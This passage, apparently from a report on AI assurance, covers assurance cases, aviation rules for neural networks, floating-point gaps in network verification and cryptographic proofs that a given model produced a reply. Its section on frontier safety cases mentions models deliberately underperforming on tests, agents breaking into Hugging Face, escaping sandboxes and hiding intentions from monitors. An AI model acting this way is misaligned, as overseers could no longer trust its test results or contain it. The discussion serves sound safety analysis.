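The work also uncovered hundreds of bugs that tests had missed, including one in libexpat, a popular program for reading structured documents. A fault in an image decoder appeared only with an input of about 64 megabytes and more than two gigabytes of memory. A fuzzer that tries small random files could run for years without finding it, for the same reason that 10,000 random samples usually missed the corner of the unit square. Claude also repaired bugs and wrote new proofs for the repaired code.

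Anthropic stressed that verified software can still have bugs. Each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions that it states. The programs must run as a single thread, with all their code in one file, inside a model of the Linux operating system. The Linux model is a world model, though a small and convenient one. People designed Linux and have its complete source code, so they can check the model against Linux itself far more easily than they could check a model of human biology.

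These proofs are all about ordinary code. A neural network wrote them, but nobody has proved anything comparable about the network itself. That fits Tegmark and Omohundro's expectation that verified code would replace networks in powerful systems. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that it can. He likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't believe programs that people can read will outperform machine learning at the tasks it does best, and those tasks would still need some other safety argument. He also thinks a world with only AI tools would not last, because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and doing it.

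As proofs become easier to produce, the rest of the argument becomes more important. Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, people will have to trust only the specifications and the assumptions around them. The effort needed to write those has fallen less than for any other part of the work.

### Testing the model itself

Measurement could show whether a particular world model is good enough. The builders would have to state in advance a range for each outcome and how often they expect outcomes to fall outside it. Once the system was running, a monitor would count these misses. If the misses stayed within the stated rate over a long period of real use, including periods when conditions changed, critics would have much less reason to say that the model had only moved the problem. If the misses exceeded that rate, the proof could no longer rely on the model as a premise.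 ARIA plans for its tools to check at run time whether observations are consistent with the model.

For the turbine, a second, heated gauge could test the claim that the first is off by more than 0.1 in at most one hour in 1,000. About 3,000 independent hours without such an error would support the claim at 95 per cent confidence. The test would have to include plenty of winter and would take much longer than 3,000 hours, because ice can last for days, so neighbouring hours are far from independent.

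A model can also pass such a test by predicting almost nothing. A model that allowed any reading on the gauge would never be wrong, but it couldn't support a proof that the tower is safe. So a model's error estimates have to be accurate, and its predictions have to be narrow enough for a verifier to prove something people care about. An electricity grid would be a good place to try this, since it produces new measurements every second. A chatbot's advice would be far harder, because somebody would have to decide what counts as harm and then find out, perhaps years later, whether it happened.

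## The case for arguments that use both kinds of inference

The safety argument for the turbine's tower needs both kinds of inference. An engineer deduces that the tower is safe if the gauge is accurate enough, and someone has to watch the gauge to find out whether it is that accurate. Engineers in safety-critical industries combine both kinds in an assurance case, a structured argument that uses evidence to show that a system is acceptable for a stated use. If the claim is about safety, they call it a safety case. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define a safety case as an argument about deployment in a given context, so a case for a drone over farmland does not cover the same drone near an airport.

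On this view, a certificate can combine verification and evaluation, using proofs for some claims and tests for others, as long as its writers state what each proof or test supports and why together they are enough.

### The parts of an assurance case

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, trace the idea to the 1970s, when "structured safety cases" first required an argument explaining how a system's design, checks and tests combine to make it safe. In the 1990s engineers began to organise these arguments as trees. The top claim is the conclusion, and it is supported by subclaims, which may have subclaims of their own. The lowest subclaims rest on evidence such as test results or inspection records.

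One example is the claim that a testing process is sound. It has three subclaims, each of which needs its own evidence: the test procedure is sound, the tested software is the software that will actually run, and the oracle (whatever decides if a test result is correct) is sound.

A defeater is a reason to doubt some part of the case. A rebutting defeater is evidence that a claim is false, such as a crash report. An undercutting defeater only shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim. For example, suppose the evidence for the oracle is that it worked well on the previous version of the software. If the requirements have changed, that record doesn't show that the oracle works for the changed requirements, although it may still do so.

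### Deductive steps and weighed evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby write that the reasoning steps in most assurance cases are often inductive, their word for ampliative. In their framework, Assurance 2.0, every step from subclaims to a claim should eventually be deductive. Ampliative judgment then belongs in the evidential steps at the bottom of the argument tree, where a person decides whether an observation is good enough evidence to accept a claim about the world.

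Making a step deductive usually takes an extra premise, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a side claim. The three subclaims about testing don't entail that the process is sound, because something else could be wrong with it. They do if a side claim states that the process can be unsound only if one of the three is false. That side claim needs its own evidence, such as a systematic search for other hazards. Engineers may not have this evidence early in a project, so Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder that reads "something missing here" so that nobody forgets the gap.

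They also want evidence to discriminate between a claim and its negation. One measure they describe, from the philosophers John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

(*P*(*e* given *c*) − *P*(*e* given not-*c*)) / (*P*(*e* given *c*) + *P*(*e* given not-*c*)),

where *P*(*e* given *c*) is the probability of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true. It is close to 1 for strong evidence, 0 for worthless evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

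The 10,000 tests without a failure from the section on sampling show how much the measure depends on the alternative. Let *c* be the claim that the network never fails, which gives a clean run probability 1. If the only alternative is that the network fails on one input in 1,000, a clean run would be extremely unlikely under it, and the measure is about 0.9999. If the alternative is the unit-square network that fails on one input in 80,000, a clean run would still have an 88 per cent chance, and the measure is about 0.06. Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning numbers, since the probabilities are personal judgments, but they think that asking the question even informally protects engineers from seeing only what supports their own system.

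No assurance case removes all doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby call a case indefeasible if its writers have searched thoroughly for defeaters, dealt with those that would change the conclusion, and made a conscious decision about the doubts that remain.

### A short case for a collision-avoidance network

An unmanned aircraft might use a neural network that, like those in ACAS Xu, advises turns to avoid one other aircraft, the intruder. Suppose the engineers want to show that the network gives unacceptable advice in at most 4 out of 10,000 encounters. The numbers in this example are invented.

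The starting point is a domain *D*, which contains every reading the sensors could give for an intruder coming from the left, as long as the sensors' error stays within a fixed limit.

| | Claim | Support | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The network advises a right turn for every reading in *D* | A proof that a separate program has checked | Explicative |
| 2 | A right turn is acceptable whenever the intruder comes from the left | Pilots' judgment and flight trials | Ampliative |
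| 3 | The sensors' error exceeds the limit in at most 1 encounter in 10,000 | 30,000 recorded encounters without a larger error | Ampliative |
| 4 | If the intruder comes from elsewhere and the error is within the limit, the advice is unacceptable at most 3 times in 10,000 | 10,000 simulated encounters of this kind without unacceptable advice | Ampliative |
| 5 | Encounters in use follow the same distribution as the recorded and simulated ones | Comparison with radar records | Ampliative |
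| 6 | The aircraft runs the network that the engineers verified and tested | Inspection of the installed software | Ampliative |
| 7 | The network gives unacceptable advice in at most 4 encounters in 10,000 | Claims 1 to 6 | Explicative |

The last step is a short proof. Suppose the network gives unacceptable advice in some encounter. If the sensors' error was above the limit, then by claim 3 such cases occur at a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. If the error was within the limit, the intruder cannot have come from the left, because the reading would then have been in *D* and the network would have advised a right turn, which would have been acceptable. So the intruder came from elsewhere, and by claim 4 those cases occur at a rate of at most 3 in 10,000. By claim 5, both limits also hold in actual use, so the total rate is at most 4 in 10,000.

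Claim 1 provides a guarantee that testing could not. The engineers didn't have to sample encounters from the left, and as long as the sensors stay accurate, a hostile pilot approaching from that side cannot find an angle that makes the network advise anything but a right turn. The proof doesn't cover the other six-sevenths of the table, but if the top claim turns out to be false, the proof is the part of the argument least likely to be at fault.

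The next step is to look for defeaters. The network receives data about only one intruder, and a second might be flying on the right. Turning away from the first would then bring the aircraft closer to the second, which rebuts claim 2. The engineers could restrict the top claim to encounters with a single intruder, or find out how often a second one appears and add that rate to the total. A reviewer might also notice that all 30,000 recorded encounters took place in dry weather. Nobody has shown that the sensors do badly in rain, but the records no longer support claim 3 for an aircraft that will fly in it. Both defeaters are about the world outside the network, so further verification of the network would not have revealed them.

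### Can every reasoning step be deductive?

Stephen Toulmin, a philosopher whose work influenced the notations for assurance cases, argued in *The Uses of Argument* (1958) that most practical arguments are not deductive and that logicians should stop judging them as if they were. In his account, we get from the facts to the claim by using a general rule, which he called a warrant, and most warrants have exceptions.

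Claim 2 shows the problem for Assurance 2.0. It states that a right turn is *always* acceptable when the intruder comes from the left, which is almost certainly false because there could be a second intruder or a mountain in the way. The engineers can list the exceptions they think of, but they can hardly be confident that the list is complete. They could instead say that a right turn is *usually* acceptable, which is true, but then claim 7 no longer follows. A critic could reasonably say it would be more honest to admit that the subclaims make the top claim likely but don't entail it.

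Bloomfield and Rushby have a partial answer. They follow natural language deductivism, which treats an informal argument as an approximation to a valid proof and requires only that its premises be plausible. They also accept that a deductive step sometimes seems impossible. Their rule is to be inductive "only as strictly necessary", and to acknowledge the gap and give it special attention. A rate can often replace the word "usually", as in claims 3 and 4, which makes the step deductive again. This works well for sensor errors, which someone can count, but badly for exceptions that nobody has thought of.

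An added premise only makes the doubt explicit, so the two sides disagree more about where to record the doubt than about how much to believe the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby have the stronger argument here, because reviewers can challenge a written side claim. Deductive steps also let software do some of the reviewing. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) describes how to analyse Assurance 2.0 cases with a logic-programming engine. The danger is that adding "there are no other hazards" makes almost any step deductive, so engineers can satisfy the form of the rule without learning anything.

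*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) recommends the same separation of inductive from deductive reasoning for self-driving vehicles. It also adds counter-cases, in which someone argues for the opposite of the top claim. This is a sensible precaution against empty side claims, since a person trying to show that the car is dangerous has good reason to look for hazards left out of the original argument.

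### Combining confidence

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) explains that under ISO/IEC 15026, the international standard for assurance cases, confidence in a conclusion depends on both the inference and each premise. Small doubts therefore add up, as they did for the proof with ten empirical premises.

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a seven-component fragment of a case about AI-assisted hacking. They found that a reader would need 99.3 per cent confidence in every component to be 95 per cent confident in the conclusion. They got this result both by adding up the doubts (7 × 0.7 per cent is 4.9 per cent) and by multiplying the probabilities (0.993⁷ is about 0.952). A case with 50 such components would need about 99.9 per cent confidence in each for the same confidence in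 its conclusion. Barrett and colleagues suspect that this will be very hard to reach, especially for claims about the future.

The collision-avoidance case has the same problem. Claims 3 and 4 each use a 95 per cent confidence bound. If the engineers treat that figure as a degree of belief, which requires a prior, and allow a doubt of 1 per cent for each of claims 2, 5 and 6, the doubts add up to 13 per cent. They can then be at least 87 per cent confident that the failure rate is at most 4 in 10,000. The failure rate is part of the claim, while the 87 per cent measures how strongly the argument supports it. A developer can often increase that confidence by making a weaker claim, such as one that allows a higher failure rate.

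Independent arguments for the same claim would greatly reduce doubt about it. Two arguments that each leave a 10 per cent doubt together leave only 1 per cent if nothing could make both fail at once, but that condition is hard to meet. If both arguments depend on the same simulator, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the simulator is wrong, combining them cannot reduce the doubt much below 5 per cent. Barrett and colleagues mention using several diverse arguments for one claim as a possible improvement, and leave open whether practical methods can reach the confidence that catastrophic risks would require.

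To estimate the individual probabilities, Barrett and colleagues tried a version of the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, compare their reasoning and revise. They used language models in place of the experts. This makes the estimates easier to reproduce and inspect, but a panel of models could repeat the same mistake every time.

Another approach is to count defeaters. If engineers have identified ten and resolved nine, they report confidence as 9|10. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) explains that the method doesn't define how much confidence should rise when a defeater is resolved. The score therefore gives a trivial doubt the same weight as a fatal one, and a team that looks harder for defeaters can score worse than one that searches less thoroughly. Bloomfield and Rushby have since argued that no single measurement can capture confidence,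 which is probably right, but someone still has to decide whether to approve the aircraft for flight.

### What aviation regulators accept

Regulators already accept proof in place of some tests for ordinary aircraft software, under DO-333, a supplement to the software standard DO-178C. The rules for neural networks are unfinished. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA, has published guidance in an AI Concept Paper, now in its second issue. A central part of the guidance, "learning assurance", sets objectives for how developers train a network and check the result.

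Two of the objectives concern stability. A trained network is stable if small changes in its input do not cause large changes in its output, and a learning algorithm is stable if small changes in the training data do not produce a very different network. In 2023 EASA and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace completed a joint study, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, on using formal methods to meet these objectives. Their example was a network that estimates how much longer an aircraft part will last, similar to the networks in the aircraft-maintenance benchmark at VNN-COMP. Verifiers are well suited to checking the stability of a trained network, because it is close to local robustness. The stability of a learning algorithm is much harder to prove because it concerns all the networks that training might have produced. The study proposed formal methods as one way to meet the objectives, and developers may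 use other evidence.

EASA relies more on data for its other objectives. It reports that its research project on approving machine learning investigated whether the data represent the conditions of use, what guarantees developers can give about inputs outside the training data, and how robust the networks are. The results went into the second issue of the Concept Paper and will support rulemaking task RMT.0742. EASA released the first proposal under that task, NPA 2025-07, for comment in November 2025. The Concept Paper is not law, so a manufacturer that follows it today is anticipating rules that could still change.

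Some engineers hope to replace the statistical part of the argument with proof. In *Ensuring Machine Learning Generalization in Avionics Using Formal Methods*, Arthur Clavière of Collins Aerospace presents a formal bound on a network's error on unseen data, where developers would normally give a statistical bound with a confidence level. A verifier can prove how far a network's output varies between two tested inputs, but the error on an unseen input also depends on the right answer there, which the weights do not contain. Any such proof therefore needs a premise about how quickly the right answer can change from one input to another, and for a worn engine part that premise is empirical.

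A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, is also writing the industry's own standard, known as both ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025. SAE International (2025) gave a publication target of June 2026, while EUROCAE has listed the document as a draft due by 31 December 2026. It is a process standard, so it covers how developers build and check a system and doesn't certify any particular network. Tests and proofs can both serve as evidence that a developer has carried out a check. The step from "the developer followed the process" to "the aircraft is safe enough" is ampliative, and its main support is the record of earlier products built the same way, which hardly exists yet for networks.

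A neural network with fixed weights gives the same output every time it receives the same input, so EUROCAE's description of AI systems as fundamentally non-deterministic, unlike other aircraft software, is misleading for these networks. Engineers struggle to predict the output for inputs they haven't tried. This is a different problem, which proof can partly solve.

The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, published in 2023, is the most favourable to proof. It describes how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness, including how to choose the properties to prove and the domain over which to prove them. It neither requires anyone to verify a network nor sets a failure rate that tests must establish. An earlier part of the same series surveys statistical and empirical methods. A company that follows ISO/IEC 24029-2 will have good evidence for a claim like claim 1 in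 the table, but will still need to support the other five claims.

### Developers' safety cases for frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems, and no verifier can handle them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of these models should still be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The same year, Anthropic sketched some safety cases for an imaginary model that might be able to cause a catastrophe, and whose developers could not rule out that it was deliberately doing badly on tests of its abilities.

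The hacking case that Barrett and colleagues examined is an "inability" argument, which claims that a model is too weak to do serious harm. Its top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. One subclaim is that the model would give no real help to people carrying out conventional attacks, and the other is that it poses no risk of novel ones. This step is close to deductive. If every attack is either conventional or novel, and neither kind poses an unacceptable risk, no unacceptable risk is left. (Two risks could each be acceptable and still be too much together, but these subclaims are strong enough to exclude that.)

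Every inference below that step is ampliative. Testers try to get the model to hack something, it fails, and they infer that it can't. But better prompting might have succeeded, or the model might have deliberately underperformed. OpenAI can hardly make this argument for its strongest models after July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A developer in that position has to argue that safeguards will contain the model or that the model can be trusted, and both arguments are harder to support with a list of failed attempts.

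In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not deployment.

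The technical evidence falls under three headings. For alignment, developers review the training data and track whether models detect that they are being tested. For containment, they attack their own sandboxes, the closed environments in which models run, and fix the weaknesses they find. For monitoring, they use systems that check for misbehaviour and automatically pause a run if nobody responds to a priority alert in time.

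All this evidence is ampliative. If a team of models tries to escape from a sandbox and fails, the next team may still succeed. Such attempts are more demanding than random tests, but they are not draws from a known distribution, so not even the rule of three applies. Proof is most promising for the ordinary software. For example, a verifier might be able to settle whether an unanswered alert always pauses the run, because that is a question about code that people wrote.

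The argument that combines the layers of protection could also be deductive. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers, arranged so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit harm. OpenAI evaluates whether the combined protections are sufficient at each stage. If harm requires every layer to fail, the chance of harm is no greater than the chance that all of them fail together. If each layer fails one time in 100 and the failures are independent, all four fail together one time in 100 million. But a model that hides its intentions could defeat the alignment tests and the monitors at once, and the real figure might then be closer to one in 100. Only evidence about joint failures can support a figure much smaller than that.

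OpenAI's guidelines also set out how to search for defeaters. According to Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a colleague must look for flaws in each case, estimate the risk independently and write a dissent, which the training team must answer. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist can then each veto the training run. OpenAI plans to pause every affected run if a newly discovered problem undermines the case. Barrett and colleagues recommend that some challengers come from outside the company, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. OpenAI would give auditors enough access to check a case, but the person writing the dissent would still work for the company whose run it might stop.

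Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, welcomed the guidelines in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* but doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He worries, among other things, about the habit of enumerating risks. A list of known dangers, each with its own safeguard, supports the conclusion that a model is safe only if the list is complete. For a collision-avoidance network, engineers can at least search the ways two aircraft can meet, but nobody has a comparable list of what a model more capable than its predecessors might do.

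## Whether the proof is about the network that actually runs

The safety argument for the collision-avoidance network included the claim that the aircraft runs the network the engineers verified and tested. Inspecting the installed software can show that the weights are the right ones. But most verifiers prove properties of the function the weights define in exact arithmetic, and no computer evaluates that function exactly. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should verify actual programs instead of idealised descriptions of them, or show that guarantees about the descriptions also hold for the programs. Researchers call the difference between the description and the program the implementation gap.

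### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a limited number of digits. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits and the 64-bit format about sixteen. After each addition or multiplication, the processor rounds the result to a number that the format can hold, so the order of the additions matters. In 64-bit arithmetic,

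(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

In the first line, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, and the error carries through to the total. In the second, 0.2 + 0.3 comes out as exactly 0.5.

A single unit in a large network may add thousands of products. A simple program on one processor core adds them from left to right, while a graphics processor splits the sum among many cores and then combines the subtotals. How it does this depends on the chip, the software library and the batch size (the number of inputs processed together). The same prompt sent twice to an online service can therefore produce slightly different numbers because the service was receiving more requests the second time. So a network with fixed weights is certain to give the same output for the same input only if the program also fixes the order of its arithmetic.

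These differences are usually tiny. The two-input network *y* = ReLU(*s*) − ReLU(*s* − 1) never exceeds 1 in exact arithmetic, and its specification allows up to 1.5, so an error in the seventh digit cannot make it fail. Rounding matters when a property holds only narrowly. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the activation function SoftSign, which returns *x*/(|*x*| + 1). In exact arithmetic, its output never falls as *x* rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it returns 0.9375 for an input of 15 and 0.93749994 for an input of 15.00000286. A proof that the mathematical function never decreases therefore does not hold for the program.

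### Theoretical and practical soundness

Verifiers also compute in floating point, and carefully designed ones account for their own rounding errors by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output the deployed program could produce. They prove that a theoretically sound verifier may not be practically sound.

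To see why, suppose a machine keeps only two significant digits and has to add 4, 3, 3, 100 and −100. The exact total is 10. Adding from left to right gives running totals of 4, 7, 10, 110 and 10, none of which need rounding, so a verifier that follows this order computes the interval [10, 10]. If the deployed program instead starts with 100, it rounds 104 to 100, loses both 3s in the same way, subtracts 100 and returns 0, which is outside the verifier's interval even though that interval contains the exact total.

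If the verifier had followed the program's order, its interval after the first addition would have been [100, 110], whose endpoints are the two nearest numbers the machine can hold. The remaining steps would have widened the interval and given a final result of [0, 30], which contains both answers.

Szász and colleagues proved that interval bounds are sound for the deployed program if it always adds in one known order and the verifier follows that order with the same precision and rounding rules. If the program might use any order, a verifier that follows the wrong one will miss a possible output for some sums. The verifier could look for the orders that give the lowest and highest results, but Szász and colleagues suspect this is NP-hard in general. They also proved that the obvious shortcut of adding the largest numbers first does not always find the lowest result. Linear bounds and zonotopes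 have the same weakness, since for a plain sum they reduce to interval arithmetic or a slightly wider version of it. None of the eight existing verifiers that Szász and colleagues tested was practically sound.

A verifier can avoid the search for the worst order by using a cruder bound. If a program adds *n* numbers, a standard theorem limits the total rounding error to

(*n* − 1) · *u* · (the sum of their absolute values),

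where *u* is the largest relative error in rounding one result. This holds for every order. On the two-digit machine *u* is 0.05, so the error is at most 4 × 0.05 × 210 = 42, and the result must lie between −32 and 52. That is a very wide interval, but with 32-bit numbers *u* is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ and the same sum would be wrong by at most about 0.00005. The bound becomes a problem when a network adds very large numbers that nearly cancel.

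### Certificates that allow for rounding

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, investigated how much rounding matters for a fast method of certifying local robustness. The method uses the margin *m*, which is the network's score for its chosen class minus its score for a rival class. It also uses a Lipschitz constant *L*, a limit on how much the margin can change per unit of distance between inputs. If

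*m* > *L*ε

for every rival class, then no input within distance ε gets a different class. For example, a margin of 2 and a constant of 5 are enough for ε = 0.3, because 5 × 0.3 is only 1.5.

Murray first examined the formally verified robustness certifier he had built with Tobler and Syeda, and found false certificates for all three image classifiers on which the team had originally evaluated it. In each case, the certifier had certified an input as robust, but the 32-bit program gave a nearby input a different class. The certifier calculates in exact arithmetic, so its own rounding cannot cause an error. It also overestimates how sensitive the network is, but in these cases not by enough to absorb the network's rounding errors.

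The distances in these examples were between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, too small to matter in practice. At the distances used in the original evaluation, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search among ordinary images found no false certificates. The real-arithmetic certificates therefore seem adequate for these classifiers, but only because the classifiers' rounding errors are tiny, and the certifier never checks the size of those errors.

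Someone who controls the weights can make the rounding errors much larger. Murray modified the classifiers to do this, with little loss of accuracy. The certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 handwritten-digit images at a distance of 0.3, and the search found that at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a classifier of small photographs, at least 370 certificates, or 7.9 per cent, were false. A buyer who receives a network from an untrusted supplier would be unwise to ignore rounding.

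Rounding can shift an output by a fixed amount even when two inputs are arbitrarily close, so no Lipschitz constant, however large, describes the deployed program. Murray's new method keeps *L* for the exact function and separately bounds how far rounding could move the outputs for any input within ε. The margin then has to cover both the change in the exact function's outputs and the rounding error.

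The theory applies to fully connected networks whose activation functions introduce no rounding, so it covers ReLU but not smooth functions such as the sigmoid. It assumes that the processor rounds to the nearest available number and includes conditions that ensure no value becomes too large for the format. The extra caution lost few certificates on most models. It lost the most on the photograph classifier, but measurements from a 64-bit run before deployment recovered most of those. The check takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. The 32-bit version of ERAN, the only other public tool Murray knew of that handles floating point soundly at this size, certified almost nothing on four of five image models.

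Murray proved the theory with the proof checker Rocq but ran the experiments with a separate Python certifier that has no such proof. The certifier partly replaces the network's arithmetic as the thing people have to trust.

### Verifying the code

Verifying the program itself would cover rounding and many other implementation details. Manino and colleagues tested whether existing software verifiers can do this. Their benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, contains 912 problems written in C, ranging from single activation functions to whole networks with up to 170,000 parameters. They knew all the right answers in advance. They had built the answer into some problems, and for others they could try every input, since a single 32-bit number has only about 4.3 billion possible values.

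On average, the eight verifiers gave the right verdict on 11 per cent of the problems, the wrong verdict on 3 per cent, and no verdict on the rest. About one verdict in five was wrong, which is far too many for a tool that is supposed to provide proofs. The tools also couldn't reliably handle more than one network layer at a time.

Part of the difficulty is that C leaves some details of functions such as the hyperbolic tangent to each mathematical library, so a verifier cannot prove what a program will compute without knowing which library the program will use. Manino and colleagues supplied explicit versions of these functions, but this hardly improved the results. Most of the tools had improved a lot between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the problems came out, so the poor results may partly reflect how little attention the tools' developers had given to neural networks.

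Specialised network verifiers have handled image classifiers with 138 million parameters, but they mostly model exact arithmetic. Software verifiers model the arithmetic the computer actually uses, but they currently perform poorly on networks a thousandth of that size.

The file that describes the network is another source of doubt. Most network verifiers read networks in a format called ONNX. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that ONNX has no formal definition of what its operations compute. Its documentation describes convolution, a basic operation in image processing, in a single sentence, so readers must consult other software for the details. If the verifier and the deployed program interpret the file differently, the proof does not apply to the deployed program, even if it accounts for rounding perfectly.

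### Making the program easier to verify

Engineers can also change the deployed program to suit the proof. They can make the software add numbers in the same order every time, whatever the batch size, which usually makes it somewhat slower. A verifier that follows that order can then give practically sound bounds.

Fixed-point arithmetic is more thorough. It represents each value as a whole number of small units, such as thousandths. Adding whole numbers gives the same total in any order, if the total fits in the format. Multiplication may still need rounding, but the error has a known limit. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as a route to practically sound verification. The network must then work well with coarser numbers, and the engineers must verify and test that version rather than the one they originally trained.

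Testing has an advantage here because a tester can run the deployed program itself, with all its rounding and library code. The tests must still cover the conditions that affect the order of the arithmetic. Someone who tests an online service only at night, when few other people use it, may see only small batches. The failure rate could be different during the day, and more night-time tests would not reveal the difference.

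### Is the certified model the one that answers?

An aircraft manufacturer can compare the installed weights with the certified ones, but a hospital that uses a language model over the internet never sees the weights. To save money, the provider could replace the certified model with a cheaper one, compress its weights, shorten its context or return an old answer to a similar question. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, argues that customers can't detect these changes from the text if they are only occasional.

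A mismatch between the certified network and the one that runs undermines statistical certificates as much as proofs. If a specification concerns only a single output, the hospital may be able to check each reply directly, whichever model produced it. But a failure rate is a property of a model and can't be determined from one reply.

Some chips can sign a statement about which program they are running, but Song objects that customers then have to trust the manufacturer and the chip's security. Another option is to rerun the request, but that requires the weights, which most commercial providers keep secret.

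On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that produces a cryptographic proof for each reply. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), it uses a zkSNARK, a short proof that a computation gave a stated result. Anyone can check the proof without learning the secret values involved. The provider first publishes a commitment, a mathematical fingerprint of the weights, and then attaches a proof to each reply. The customer checks that the fingerprint, prompt, reply and proof fit together, and the check fails if the provider substitutes another model's text.

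Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with 400 billion parameters. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* gives the main measurements:

| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, enough for roughly 16 million requests |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens (pieces of text) per second on one H100 graphics processor |
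| Size of one proof | 18.78 megabytes for a 1,024-token request |
| Checking one proof | About 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one |
| Overhead per graphics processor | About 72 times that of ordinary processing, and 94 times at the heaviest load |

An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae. FlashProve would need about nine seconds at its measured rate, though the hardware may differ. Proving every reply would still take too much computation. A customer could instead demand proofs for a random sample of replies, chosen after they arrive. If 300 proofs in a row pass, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, on the share of replies that would fail the check.

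### What the cryptographic proof leaves open

FlashProve proves that a reply matches what an integer version of the model would produce if it always chose its highest-scoring token. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, but most providers serve models in floating point. Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* reports that none of 192 replies generated in floating point matched the integer model's first choice at every position. A provider would therefore have to serve the integer version, or use a looser check that allows some mismatches and doesn't establish how the text was generated. The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens of context and supports only mixture-of-experts models, which use a fraction of their weights for each token.

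A dishonest provider could publish the fingerprint of a cheaper model and still produce a valid proof for every reply. Ticong notes that the customer has to get the fingerprint from a trusted party. An evaluator who tested the model could supply it. Each proof also covers only the positions selected for checking, so the rest of the reply could have come from another source.

Anthropic used Lean to prove properties of the protocol and of a slow reference verifier. The fast C++ verifier has no such proof, although it agreed with the reference verifier on every test. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code all match.

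An accepted proof does not strictly entail that the reply is genuine. Cryptographic soundness means only that a forger with realistic computing power has a negligible chance of success, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. The risk of a forged proof is much smaller than the risk of using the wrong fingerprint.

Exame's *Anthropic cria sistema para verificar qual IA gerou uma resposta* (2026) points out that the proof arrives after the reply, so someone might act on a tampered answer before discovering the problem. More importantly, the proof doesn't show whether the answer is true or safe. If the committed model gives dangerous medical advice, FlashProve can prove that the advice came from that model. The proof is useful because it connects the reply to evidence gathered about the model by other means.

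Song wants proofs for replies from models as companies actually serve them, and objects that in earlier systems "the surrogate is not what runs". FlashProve-Next records the results of floating-point operations during a request and later proves that a random selection of them were within stated rounding limits. It compares each selected operation with a reference calculated from that operation's own recorded inputs, so rounding errors don't build up across the network. Honest providers need to know that their proofs will succeed, and in Song's measurements on five models, none of several million honestly performed operations fell outside the limits.

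FlashProve-Next guarantees only that less than a chosen share of the computation was bad, by default half. If half the computation were bad, 105 random checks would all miss it with probability 0.5^105, and even a provider that made 2^64 attempts would have about a one in two trillion chance of success. But a provider that replaces 49 per cent of the tokens in every reply is within the default limit. Lowering the limit to 10 per cent raises the total number of checks from 315 to 2,073 and makes proving about 6.6 times as much work. Song's cryptographic proof therefore contains a sampling argument, which uses the same formula a tester applies to a run without failures.

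Song labels each claim in the paper as a definition, a proof, an assumption, a measurement, an estimate or an open question. More certificates should label their claims this way, so that readers can see which ones an experiment could overturn.

### How far further proof can go

Further proof could close much of the implementation gap. The next table separates what it could establish from the premises that would remain.

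| Gap | What a proof could establish | What someone still has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding | The program's output stays within a stated distance of the exact output | The processor rounds according to the standard |
| Order of addition | The bound holds for every order, or the code always uses one order | The deployed service uses the library and settings in the proof |
| Translation and compilation | The compiled code computes the function that the verifier analysed | The description of the processor's instructions is correct |
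| Substitution of the model | The checked part of a reply matches the committed weights | The fingerprint is that of the certified model |

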